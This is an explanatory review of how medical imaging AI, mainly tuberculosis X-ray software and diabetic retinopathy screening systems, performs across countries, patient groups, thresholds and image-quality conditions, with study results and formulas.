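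The details by country come from an earlier version of the study with 3,927 people and five products, *An independent, multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2024). Its reference standard used sputum tests, so it did not depend on anyone's reading of an X-ray. Participants gave up to three sputum samples for culture and for Xpert Ultra, a rapid test for the bacterium's genetic material. People counted as having tuberculosis if either test found it, and as not having it if Xpert Ultra and at least two cultures were negative. The researchers excluded everyone else. FIND, a Geneva organisation that also runs a testing platform for such products, ran the software. The developers never saw the images and had used none of them for training.

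The preprint gives AUCs of 0.774 to 0.819, but these probably understate how well the five products rank patients. Each AUC equals the average of the product's sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, apart from rounding. This happens when the AUC is computed from yes-or-no answers instead of the full range of scores.

Worodria and colleagues first used a single threshold for each product across all seven countries. For CAD4TB, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100, they chose 36.31 because it gave 90% sensitivity across all the participants together. That threshold was therefore already tuned to the average of these countries, unlike one brought in from elsewhere. Even so, sensitivity ranged from 80% to 95.5% between countries, and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only South Africa met both parts of the WHO target, with 93.3% sensitivity and 71.6% specificity.

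They then set a separate threshold for each country, again for 90% sensitivity. The preprint's text gives the resulting specificities for six of the countries as two ranges.

| Country | Confirmed tuberculosis | Medium or high bacterial load | CAD4TB sensitivity at 36.31 | CAD4TB specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 131 of 316 (41.5%) | 75% | Above 90% | 76.7–80.9% |
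| Uganda | 308 of 927 (33.2%) | 67% | Below 90% | 64.4–68.3% |
| Vietnam | 201 of 664 (30.3%) | 44% | Above 90% | 76.7–80.9% |
| South Africa | 90 of 477 (18.9%) | 52% | 93.3% | 76.7–80.9% |
| Tanzania | 35 of 224 (15.6%) | 25% | 80% | 47.6% |
| Philippines | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 40% | Below 90% | 64.4–68.3% |
| India | 50 of 547 (9.1%) | 33% | Below 90% | 64.4–68.3% |

The bacterial load column covers people with a positive Xpert Ultra result.

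The shared threshold was too low in Madagascar and Vietnam. The software caught more than 90% of the sick but sent too many healthy people for testing, and raising the threshold brought both sensitivity and specificity above the target. In Tanzania, the scores did not separate the sick from the healthy well enough. Lowering the threshold there to reach 90% sensitivity cut specificity to 47.6%, so the software would have flagged about 99 of the 189 people without tuberculosis. Another product, qXR, did better in Tanzania, reaching 64% specificity at 90% sensitivity.

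The Tanzanian result comes from only 35 people with tuberculosis. CAD4TB found 28 of them, a sensitivity of 80%, and the margin of error includes 90%. The threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the scores of three or four people.

Worodria and colleagues suggest that CAD4TB did badly in Tanzania because patients there had fewer bacteria in their sputum, and such patients may have less visible lung damage. Results from the Philippines and India fit this explanation, but in Uganda sensitivity missed the target even though two-thirds of patients had a medium or high bacterial load. The Ugandan site used film X-rays until late 2022, which might help explain the shortfall. A quarter of its participants also had HIV, but South Africa had a higher share and met the target.

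These country thresholds also look somewhat better than they would with new patients, because the researchers chose and tested each one on the same people. The study left out X-rays the software could not process, which a clinic would have to deal with. CAD4TB gave an error or an invalid result for about 2% of participants.

### Groups that a new threshold did not help

With the shared threshold, the products tended to miss more tuberculosis in women and people with HIV, and to raise more false alarms in men and people who had previously had tuberculosis. Worodria and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to reach 90% sensitivity, as they had for each country.

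| Group | CAD4TB specificity | Best specificity among the five products |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 73.0% | Not stated |
| Women | 63.8% | 68.8% (INSIGHT CXR) |
| People with HIV | 46% | 53% (qXR) |
| People with past tuberculosis | 58.2% | 58.2% (CAD4TB) |

Results reached the target for men and came close for women with one product, but no product came near it for people with HIV or past tuberculosis. The 2026 version adds people aged 50 and over to the groups whose results did not improve when each group had its own threshold. Diabetes made little difference.

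The reasons are partly biological. People with both HIV and tuberculosis often have few bacteria and little visible damage in their lungs, so their X-rays can look almost normal. Scars from past tuberculosis can look like active disease, and so can silicosis, a lung disease that miners get from dust. Moving the threshold cannot separate two patients whose images get the same score. Human readers also have difficulty with these groups, so software that does poorly on them is not necessarily worse than a human reader.

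Adding a second test can help when changing the threshold does not. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2026) combined CAD4TB with a blood test of the immune response and reached 79.6% specificity at 90% sensitivity. That figure is for the whole cohort, so it does not measure how much the combination helps people with HIV.

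### What a positive result means when the disease is rarer

The chance that a flagged person has the disease is called the positive predictive value (PPV). As in the invented clinic of 1,000 people, it falls when the disease is rarer. If Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and π is prevalence, then

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

The numerator is the share of all people tested who are sick and flagged. The denominator adds those who are healthy and flagged. For a product that exactly meets the WHO target, with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, the results are:

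| Prevalence | Example | PPV | Laboratory tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | Madagascar's clinic patients | 68% | 1.5 |
| 22.8% | All participants in the 2024 preprint | 47% | 2.1 |
| 9.1% | India's clinic patients | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1% | A screening programme in the general population | 3% | 34 |

A laboratory that could keep up with the first three rows might not be able to keep up with the last.

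Published predictive values can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the study. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a Turkish product at its factory threshold in three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian one. All 940 patients had also had a CT scan, a detailed three-dimensional X-ray that doctors tend to order when they already suspect something. Pleural effusion was visible in 21% of the ordinary X-rays, and the researchers warn that it may be less common among patients who have only an ordinary X-ray. They had only the product's yes-or-no answers, so they could not tell whether a different threshold would have suited the four hospitals better.

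If a model states a probability, a hospital can correct it for a new prevalence. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of disease, given an image, are the odds before anyone looked at the image multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more common such an image is among the sick than among the healthy. Changing the prevalence changes only the first factor. If p is the model's probability at the old prevalence π, the probability p′ at the new prevalence π′ is given by

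p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

A patient with a 50% probability of disease where prevalence is 22.8% has odds of 1. Moving to a place where prevalence is 1% multiplies those odds by 0.0101/0.295, the ratio of the prevalence odds, or 0.034. The patient's probability is then about 3%.

This works only if the likelihood ratio is the same in both places. Sick people must produce the same mix of images in both, and so must healthy people. Images of the sick will differ if patients in the new country come to the clinic earlier, with less lung damage. Scars from old tuberculosis, if common there, will change the images of healthy people, and a different X-ray machine can change the images of both groups. The formula doesn't correct for these differences, so the corrected probabilities will be wrong with no sign of the error.

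A difference in prevalence alone cannot make a model miss a larger share of the sick. If sick patients produce the same images in two countries, they also get the same scores, so an unchanged threshold finds the same share of them however rare the disease is. Apart from chance, CAD4TB's sensitivity could therefore vary between the seven countries only if the patients, the images or the way laboratories confirmed the disease also varied.

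The correction also has to start from a true probability, and tuberculosis products do not provide one. In a Ugandan screening study of qXR, whose scores run from 0 to 1, only 2.9% of the people tested who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 had tuberculosis.

### Thresholds from one study applied in another

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays of 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without, all from a national survey in South Africa. The best two products, Lunit and Nexus, had AUCs of 0.902 and 0.897. With the threshold at the midpoint of the scoring scale, as some manufacturers recommend, Nexus found 89.1% of the cases, while two other products found fewer than half.

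In the South African survey, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 3 out of 100. The same version had needed a threshold of 50 in an earlier evaluation, and that threshold would have found only 64.0% of the South African cases. Thresholds that gave three products more than 95% sensitivity in a Vietnamese study would have given them 83%, 66% and 76% in South Africa.

Country is not the main reason for these gaps. At the South African clinic in the seven-country study, version 7 of CAD4TB found 93.3% of cases with a threshold of 36.31. In the South African survey, the same version needed a threshold of 3 to find 90%. The clinic patients had all been coughing for at least two weeks, whereas 57% of the people with tuberculosis in the survey reported no symptoms. People without symptoms probably have less lung damage and so get lower scores. The two studies may also have used different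 X-ray machines. Either way, a single threshold for South Africa would be wrong for one of these uses.

Past tuberculosis also made qXR less accurate. To find 90% of cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 in people who had never had the disease and 0.34 in those who had. At these thresholds, its specificity was 66.2% in the first group and only 33.0% in the second.

Thresholds sometimes work in new populations. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm*, from 2018, describes a tuberculosis model whose developers set a threshold for 98% sensitivity on their own images. On six external datasets from several countries, that threshold gave sensitivities of 94.3% to 100% and specificities of 91.1% to 100%. The developers had trained the model to distinguish active tuberculosis from normal X-rays, which is easier than distinguishing it from other illnesses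 in patients who come to a clinic with a cough. If the external datasets also contained only active tuberculosis and normal X-rays, that would help explain why the threshold worked so well.

### How programmes set their own thresholds

WHO advises programmes to set thresholds locally, which means testing many people. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points requires 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis, according to the WHO toolkit that Qin and colleagues used. To find that many, a programme would have to test about 600 people where prevalence is 22.8%, and nearly 14,000 where it is 1%. In the seven-country study, only Uganda and Vietnam had enough cases.

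Public datasets can also be too small to measure sensitivity precisely. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports that the official validation set for the Guangzhou children's X-rays has 16 images, eight of them with pneumonia. If the model's score for one of those eight crosses the threshold, the measured sensitivity changes by 12.5 percentage points.

In Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières chose a starting threshold for the CAD4TB software without any confirmed diagnoses. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team introduced the software in a mobile X-ray truck in Tondo, one of the city's poorest and most crowded districts. Radiologists on the truck had been sending 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 of the earlier X-rays and found that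 a threshold of 27 would refer the same share. They started slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases.

The other limit was laboratory capacity. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, they found that only 7 of the 473 people who had scored from 28 to 31 had tuberculosis, so they raised the threshold again, to 32. They estimated that the higher threshold would have avoided 402 tests over those months and missed 7 of 340 cases.

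The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60, which would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The true share missed would be higher at any of these thresholds, because the 340 includes only people who scored 28 or more. Most people with lower scores gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so nobody knows how many of them were sick. Matching the radiologists' referral rate, as in the Manila method, keeps the laboratory from being overwhelmed but does not guarantee that the software refers the right people.

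### Should the threshold depend on age and sex?

In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) tested this in Uganda. They used qXR to screen 52,835 people, most of whom had no cough. For most of the study, anyone with a score of at least 0.1 gave sputum. They then estimated the score at which 2% of people in each age and sex group would have tuberculosis, and used it as that group's threshold. The thresholds were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women.

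Together, these four thresholds detected 76.9% of the cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold with the same specificity (96.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was no longer significant when the researchers set the thresholds at a 1% chance of tuberculosis instead. Using age alone did not help. Using the four thresholds takes almost no extra work if staff already record age and sex, but the gain of about two percentage points is small compared with the differences between countries and between clinics and surveys.

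The Ugandan rule can also conflict with the seven-country one. Worodria and colleagues wanted to find 90% of the cases in every group, and because CAD4TB missed more women, they lowered the threshold for women. Sung and colleagues wanted each laboratory test to have a similar chance of finding a case. Tuberculosis was four times as common among the men they screened as among the women, so their rule sets a very high threshold for older women. This rule finds more cases overall with the same number of tests, but an older woman with tuberculosis needs a much more abnormal X-ray than a man to get a laboratory test.

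All the Ugandan sensitivities depend on a guess about people who gave no sputum. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis, or about 44 people, compared with the 382 cases they found. If the share were 0.3%, roughly the national prevalence, about 132 of them would have had tuberculosis. The estimated AUC would then fall from 0.92 to 0.83, and sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would fall from 79.1% to 65.6%. Separate thresholds would still have an advantage of about two points.

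Specificity also depends on who is in the sample. Sung and colleagues estimated it at 83.6% in Uganda at a threshold of 0.1. Three earlier studies of the same product reported specificities from under 50% to 62% at thresholds that gave 90% sensitivity. Those studies counted only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, while the Ugandan estimate includes tens of thousands of people with clear lungs, whom any model would easily classify as negative.

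### Recalibrating with a few local labels

Instead of choosing a new threshold directly, a hospital can adjust the scores. Platt scaling, a common method, replaces each raw score s with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

and chooses a and b so that p fits a small set of local patients whose diagnoses are known. As long as a is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUC.

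Nazim-E-Alam tried this on the children's pneumonia model with 163 labelled X-rays from Bangladesh, 5% of the collection. PYCAD reports that sensitivity on the remaining images rose from about 6% to 88.3%. Specificity fell from nearly 100% to 47.9%. Repeating the procedure with 200 different samples of 163 images also restored sensitivity, but specificity varied widely between samples. Retraining the last part of the network with 326 labels did not give a better AUC than Platt scaling with the same number.

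The recalibrated model flagged 78.5% of the children, including 14 of every 100 who were flagged wrongly. The false alarms were this few only because about 73% of the children in the collection had pneumonia. In a clinic where 10% of the children had it, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 56 of every 100, and 47 of those would not have pneumonia.

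## How have systems in clinical use performed outside the populations they were built on?

Most of the evidence comes from running models on stored images. Once a clinic uses a system, its results also depend on who takes the pictures and on what happens to patients whose pictures are unreadable. Chen, Li and Lin searched for studies of AI models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using (*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, 2026). They found 510 published up to January 2024 and kept the 171 that reported enough about accuracy and patients, which covered 209,772 people. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 were in China, 31 were in the United States, about eight were in lower-middle-income countries, and none were in a low-income country.

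The table compares the average accuracy of the models with that of clinicians judging the same cases.

| Patients | AI | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the country or city where the model was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| In another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| In high- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | < 0.001 |
| In lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

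On data from outside the settings where the models were built, the models' accuracy was almost nine points lower and the clinicians' only one point lower, so harder cases probably don't fully explain the models' drop. But the first two rows come from different studies, often of different models. They also pool conditions as different as sepsis and breast cancer, and some of the models did not read images. Accuracy also depends on prevalence. The nine-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy any particular model would lose in a new setting.

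The p-value of 0.45 does not show that AI and clinicians are equally accurate outside the populations the AI was built on. To show that, researchers would have to set the largest difference they could accept, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. A calculation from the p-value gives a plausible range for AI's accuracy, from about eight points below clinicians' to about four points above. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was 5.5 points less accurate than clinicians, a gap as large as its advantage in the populations it was built on. This gap could be due to chance because there were so few studies.

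AI was significantly more accurate than clinicians for White and Asian patients, but not for Black and multiracial patients. This racial comparison is weaker still, because it is partly a comparison of countries. When a study did not report race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the country.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model that only matches clinicians can still be useful where specialists are scarce. They add that matching overworked clinicians with poor equipment may be a low standard. In their data, clinicians in lower-middle-income countries were the most accurate, though again in very few studies. Testing the argument requires studies of a single disease that define a sick patient the same way in each country, and diabetic retinopathy has the most evidence.

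### A system that kept its accuracy in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. It usually causes no symptoms until it is advanced, when treatment works less well, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A grader classifies the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (fragile new vessels are growing). Moderate or worse disease is called referable because the patient needs to see a specialist. Programmes also look for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

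Graders are scarce in many countries. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that Thailand has 1,500 eye doctors for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and that half of the doctors work in Bangkok. Tanzania has 0.8 eye doctors per million people, compared with a world average of 31.7 (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*).

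Google's system, ARDA, has the longest record outside the country where its developers are based. They trained it on more than 130,000 photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from three Indian hospital datasets. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) compiled the results below in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Sight-threatening disease means severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema.

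| Country and year of publication | Disease to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Referable | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France, 2016 | Referable | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thailand, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, 2019 (two hospitals, two versions) | Moderate or worse | 88.9–93.0% | 92.2–97.8% |
| Thailand, 2022 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
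| India, 2025 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The American and French rows use the more sensitive of two thresholds. Thailand is a better test of transfer than India, because the training data included Indian photographs. In the 2019 Thai study, the system did about as well on stored photographs as it had in the United States. In the 2022 study, it screened 7,651 patients in real time at nine primary care clinics. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes its performance there as comparable to a retina specialist's. Cleland and colleagues note that the system needed an internet connection in Thailand and worked less well when the connection was poor.

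The 2025 Indian result comes from routine use of ARDA, which had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, Brant and colleagues drew a random sample of roughly 400 photographs. American ophthalmologists graded 4,537 of these, with three graders for each. For severe or proliferative disease, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the four cases it missed as moderate, so the clinics would still have referred those patients. The clinics would not have referred 3.7% of all patients with sight-threatening disease.

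Several measures probably helped. The developers had included Indian photographs in the training data. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if all of them were unreadable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupil. The developers also set ARDA to reject photographs of doubtful quality, and clinics referred patients whose photographs it rejected. No study removed these measures one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

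The study may overstate the system's accuracy. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and the analysis left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. The sensitivity and specificity also cover only readable photographs.

### Four products in Tanzania, and one product in four countries

In 2024, Cleland and colleagues knew of no licensed retinopathy system trained on African data. For a trial in northern Tanzania they chose SELENA+, from Singapore, because it worked offline and with the programme's cameras and had already done well in Zambia. Most rival products would have sent patients' photographs to servers abroad, which Tanzanian law forbids without a formal agreement. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* reports that in Zambia,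 a model trained on Singaporean photographs had an AUC of 0.973 for referable disease and found 99.4% of sight-threatening cases.

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) gives the referable-disease results of a later comparison, which tested SELENA+ and three other products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from the Tanzanian screening programme. None of the developers had used the photographs, and graders from the English screening programme supplied the reference standard.

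| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Medios AI | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% |

The four systems' ranking by specificity is the exact reverse of their ranking by sensitivity. Different thresholds could produce that pattern, as they did with tuberculosis software, so the table doesn't show that any of the four is better than the others at detecting disease in Tanzanian retinas. Three of them found all 93 cases of proliferative disease, the most dangerous kind, and SELENA+ missed one.

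MONA's sensitivity in Tanzania was not clearly lower than in Europe. *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (Eyes On Eyecare, 2026) describes a London evaluation in which MONA found 84.2% of referable disease, less than in Tanzania. Its specificity in Tanzania was well below what Google's system achieved in Thailand and India. More than half of the 689 people in Tanzania had referable disease, a very high share for a screening programme. Many of the others may have had mild disease, which could have lowered specificity because mild disease is easier to mistake for moderate disease than a healthy retina is.

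Studies have tested Medios AI, an Indian product, in four countries. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested it in Liberia, a low-income country, and also cites an earlier Indian study. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) tested it in Dominica, in the Caribbean.

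| Country | People tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 900 people with diabetes | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Tanzania | 689 people with diabetes | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| Dominica | People with diabetes in primary care | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Liberia | 1,198 hospital outpatients | 90.9% | 99.7% |

The Liberian figures provide little evidence about people with diabetes, although they look like the best balance of sensitivity and specificity of the four. The software found 10 of the 11 people with referable disease, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could be below 60%. Only 52 of the 1,198 people were known to have diabetes, so the 99.7% specificity mainly shows that the software rarely reported retinopathy in people without diabetes. The lower sensitivity in Dominica is more worrying because it was measured in the kind of patients and clinics the developer designed the product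 for.

### What happened in northern India?

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that a retinopathy algorithm validated at 87% sensitivity reached only 60–80% in public clinics in northern India, with specificity as low as 14%. Mirugwe attributes part of the fall to cameras that photograph the eye without drops to widen the pupil.

Mirugwe's account does not match the source it cites, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. In that study, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial products on the same photographs of 500 eyes, from 250 people in and around Chandigarh. The ranges are the spread between the three products, and the paper reports no earlier sensitivity of 87% for any of them. The study therefore does not show one system performing worse after moving to a new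 setting.

The sensitivity range, taken from the article's abstract, is also doubtful because the discussion section gives 59.7% to 97.7%, which fits the counts in the results. The product with 14% specificity found nearly all the disease by flagging 446 of the 500 eyes. The other two missed too much disease, with sensitivities of 59.7% and 68.4%. Duggal and colleagues chose the second of these, which had a specificity of 96.0%, for use in a clinic. A fourth product, which had US approval, left the study after early results showed low specificity, so the published range omits at least one poor result.

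The three products also had a harder task than the systems in Thailand and Tanzania. Not all of them reported the stage of disease, so Duggal and colleagues scored them on detecting any retinopathy. Mild retinopathy may consist only of microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Missing it is less dangerous than missing referable disease, and sensitivity for any retinopathy is not comparable with sensitivity for referable disease.

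All three products graded the same photographs, so the camera cannot explain why their results differed so much. The photographs were not generally bad, since the human grader could read 96.8% of the eyes. Poor image quality may have lowered the sensitivity of all three products, but the study cannot show by how much because it included no photographs taken with pupil-dilating drops. In the 2019 study at two Indian hospitals, Google's system found 88.9% to 93.0% of moderate or worse disease using a 3nethra Classic camera from the same manufacturer.

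Image quality mattered in a study with handheld cameras. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* covers a system developed on photographs taken with fixed cameras and pupil-dilating drops. When field workers in 20 regions of India used it with handheld cameras and no drops, it detected only 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease. The camera, pupil dilation and operator all changed at once.

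The room where images are taken can matter as much as the camera. Duggal and colleagues report that stray light and power problems made 26% of images unreadable. That share fell to 4.4% after the team sealed windows, seated patients in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen, and made the equipment more reliable.

The chosen product's developer then spent four months retraining it to report the stage of disease and macular oedema, and a health centre in Punjab used it on 343 patients. The software detected 78.9% of referable disease, with a specificity of 98.1%, but only 26.5% of macular oedema. The article also reports that it detected 99.6% of all retinopathy, with a specificity of 64.7%, but these two figures are probably swapped. The software marked 124 eyes as diseased and the human graders marked 189, so it cannot have detected nearly all of them, whereas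 a sensitivity of 64.7% fits the counts. If the figures are swapped, sensitivity for any retinopathy was no better after the retraining than before.

### When the software cannot read the photograph

An unreadable photograph is a screening failure, although it doesn't count as a wrong answer. Older people have more unreadable photographs, partly because cataracts cloud the lens. In Tamil Nadu, ARDA could not grade 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. The software's judgments about which photographs are readable also often differ from those of human graders.

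| Setting | Unreadable according to the software | Unreadable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu, 4,537 photographs | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Punjab health centre, 686 eyes | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| General practices, 2026 study | 0% | 18.6% |
| Liberia, 1,357 people | Not stated | 11.7% with no readable eye |

The general practice figures come from *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*.

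ARDA was stricter than the human graders, which protects patients but takes up more of specialists' time. It rejected 947 photographs and graded 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. If clinics referred every patient with a rejected photograph, unreadable images would cause more referrals than visible retinopathy. Unreadable images may cause fewer referrals than these counts suggest, because staff may have retaken some of the rejected photographs.

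In Punjab and in the general practices, the software accepted nearly every photograph, including ones that people could not read, and gave a result for each. In Punjab, 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders could not read had cataracts, and the software classified all 21 as readable. A patient whose retina is hidden by a cataract can therefore go home with a normal result. In the general practices, the software missed 5 of 19 cases of retinopathy.

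Leaving unreadable photographs out of the analysis makes a system look better. In the Tanzanian comparison, removing photographs that human graders could not read raised sensitivity from 83.9–93.7% to 91.2–96.6%, and in Dominica sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 80.4%. The practice is common, and *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of low- and middle-income countries in which about 31 studies had excluded such images.

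Liberia shows how much this can hide. Sam and colleagues left out 232 people whose eyes they could not photograph adequately, mostly because of dense cataracts. Another 159 had no readable eye, including 28 of the 80 people known to have diabetes. The reported sensitivity covers neither group. Let g be the share of sick people with a readable photograph, Se the sensitivity for those photographs, and r the share of the remaining sick people who get an eye examination instead. Then the share of all sick people whose disease comes to light is

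g × Se + (1 − g) × r

Among people with known diabetes, 65% had a readable eye. Of everyone the team referred to the eye clinic, for any reason, 29.5% went. If both rates apply to people with retinopathy, the programme would find 0.65 × 0.909 + 0.35 × 0.295, or about 69% of cases, instead of 91%. Even this estimate excludes the 232 people with no adequate photograph. The eye clinic found referable retinopathy in at least one patient whose photograph had been unreadable.

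### Is matching a human grader enough where specialists are scarce?

The Tanzanian trial gives some support to Chen and colleagues' argument. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* summarises the results, which cover 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Half got an immediate result from the AI and spoke to a health worker in person. The others heard by telephone weeks later, after someone at a nearby hospital had read their photographs. Among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. In Rwanda, immediate AI results raised attendance from 39.6% to 51.5%.

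Patients benefited from getting results quickly and discussing them in person, so the software did not have to be more accurate than a human grader. It still had to be accurate enough to avoid sending sick people home. Even with AI, most of the Tanzanians who needed a specialist did not see one within eight weeks. At the health centre in Punjab, staff referred 64 people, but only 9 are known to have gone. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

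Replacing human graders with AI can also leave other eye diseases undiagnosed, which retinopathy accuracy scores don't measure. Cleland and colleagues point out that a human grader would usually notice other blinding diseases in the photographs, such as glaucoma, and refer the patient. SELENA+ as used in Tanzania looked only for diabetic retinopathy, so it could correctly find no retinopathy but miss another disease that was blinding the patient.

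## Do the failures come from patients, equipment, disease mix or labels?

A fall in accuracy at a new site is hard to explain when several things change at once, as they did in the Indian study with handheld retinal cameras. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts the possible differences into five kinds, including "population shift", which other researchers call demographic shift.

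| Kind of shift | What differs | Imaging example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Who the patients are | A model trained mostly on older people's brain scans meets younger brains, which differ in size and appearance | Often none needed, if the training data included enough such patients |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Pneumonia is far more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays than in NIH's | Reweighting, if the new prevalence is known |
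| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | Tuberculosis often does less visible damage in people with HIV | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | How staff take the image | A research MRI scanner has a magnet twice as strong as an ordinary hospital's | Standardising the images, which helps in part |
| Annotation | How experts label the image | Senior radiologists and trainees disagree about the same X-ray | Labelling the images again |

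Which kinds can occur depends on where the label comes from. Let Y be the diagnosis, Z the patient's true anatomy and X the image. If the label records the disease itself, as a laboratory culture does, the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)

Prevalence shift changes P(Y), manifestation shift changes P(Z | Y) and acquisition shift changes P(X | Z). If the label comes from someone reading the image, the order is different:

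P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X)

Here population shift changes P(Z) and annotation shift changes P(Y | X). Castro and colleagues tell the two cases apart by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. An edit would not change a culture result, but it could change a radiologist's opinion. Labels extracted from radiology reports fall between the two, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

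Castro and colleagues argue that when labels come from reading images, a population shift does no harm by itself, provided the model is flexible enough and its training images cover the range of new patients. For example, a model trained on scans from many 30-year-olds has no special difficulty with a new 30-year-old's scan. So when a model fails in a group, either its training data lacked such people or something else differs along with age or ancestry.

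Several of these factors usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin photographs from American clinics with others from Australia and New Zealand. The cameras, patients, prevalence of disease and season all differed. For two American chest X-ray collections, from Stanford and the NIH, the same paper describes the factors behind the change in behaviour as unknown. Testing a model in a second country measures how much its performance drops, but not which difference caused the drop. To attribute it to demographics, researchers need a comparison in which the other factors stay the same.

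### African brain scans and the size of the training set

A model may also do worse on African data simply because there is less of it to learn from. Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, tried to remove that difference. They used BraTS-Africa, a public collection of 146 brain tumour MRI studies from sub-Saharan hospitals, and a random 150 cases from a larger Dutch collection. The task was to outline the tumour. If A is the model's outline and B is the expert's, the Dice score measures their overlap:

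Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 0 when the outlines do not touch and 1 when they match exactly. The researchers used half of each collection to train a conventional U-Net and outlining layers added to two foundation models, then tested them on the other half. They did this with five random splits. They also tested two other foundation models, MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2, without this training.

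| Model | BraTS-Africa | Dutch, 150 cases | Dutch, with 625 more training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MedSAM2 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Medical-SAM2 | 0.57 | 0.70 | Not tested |

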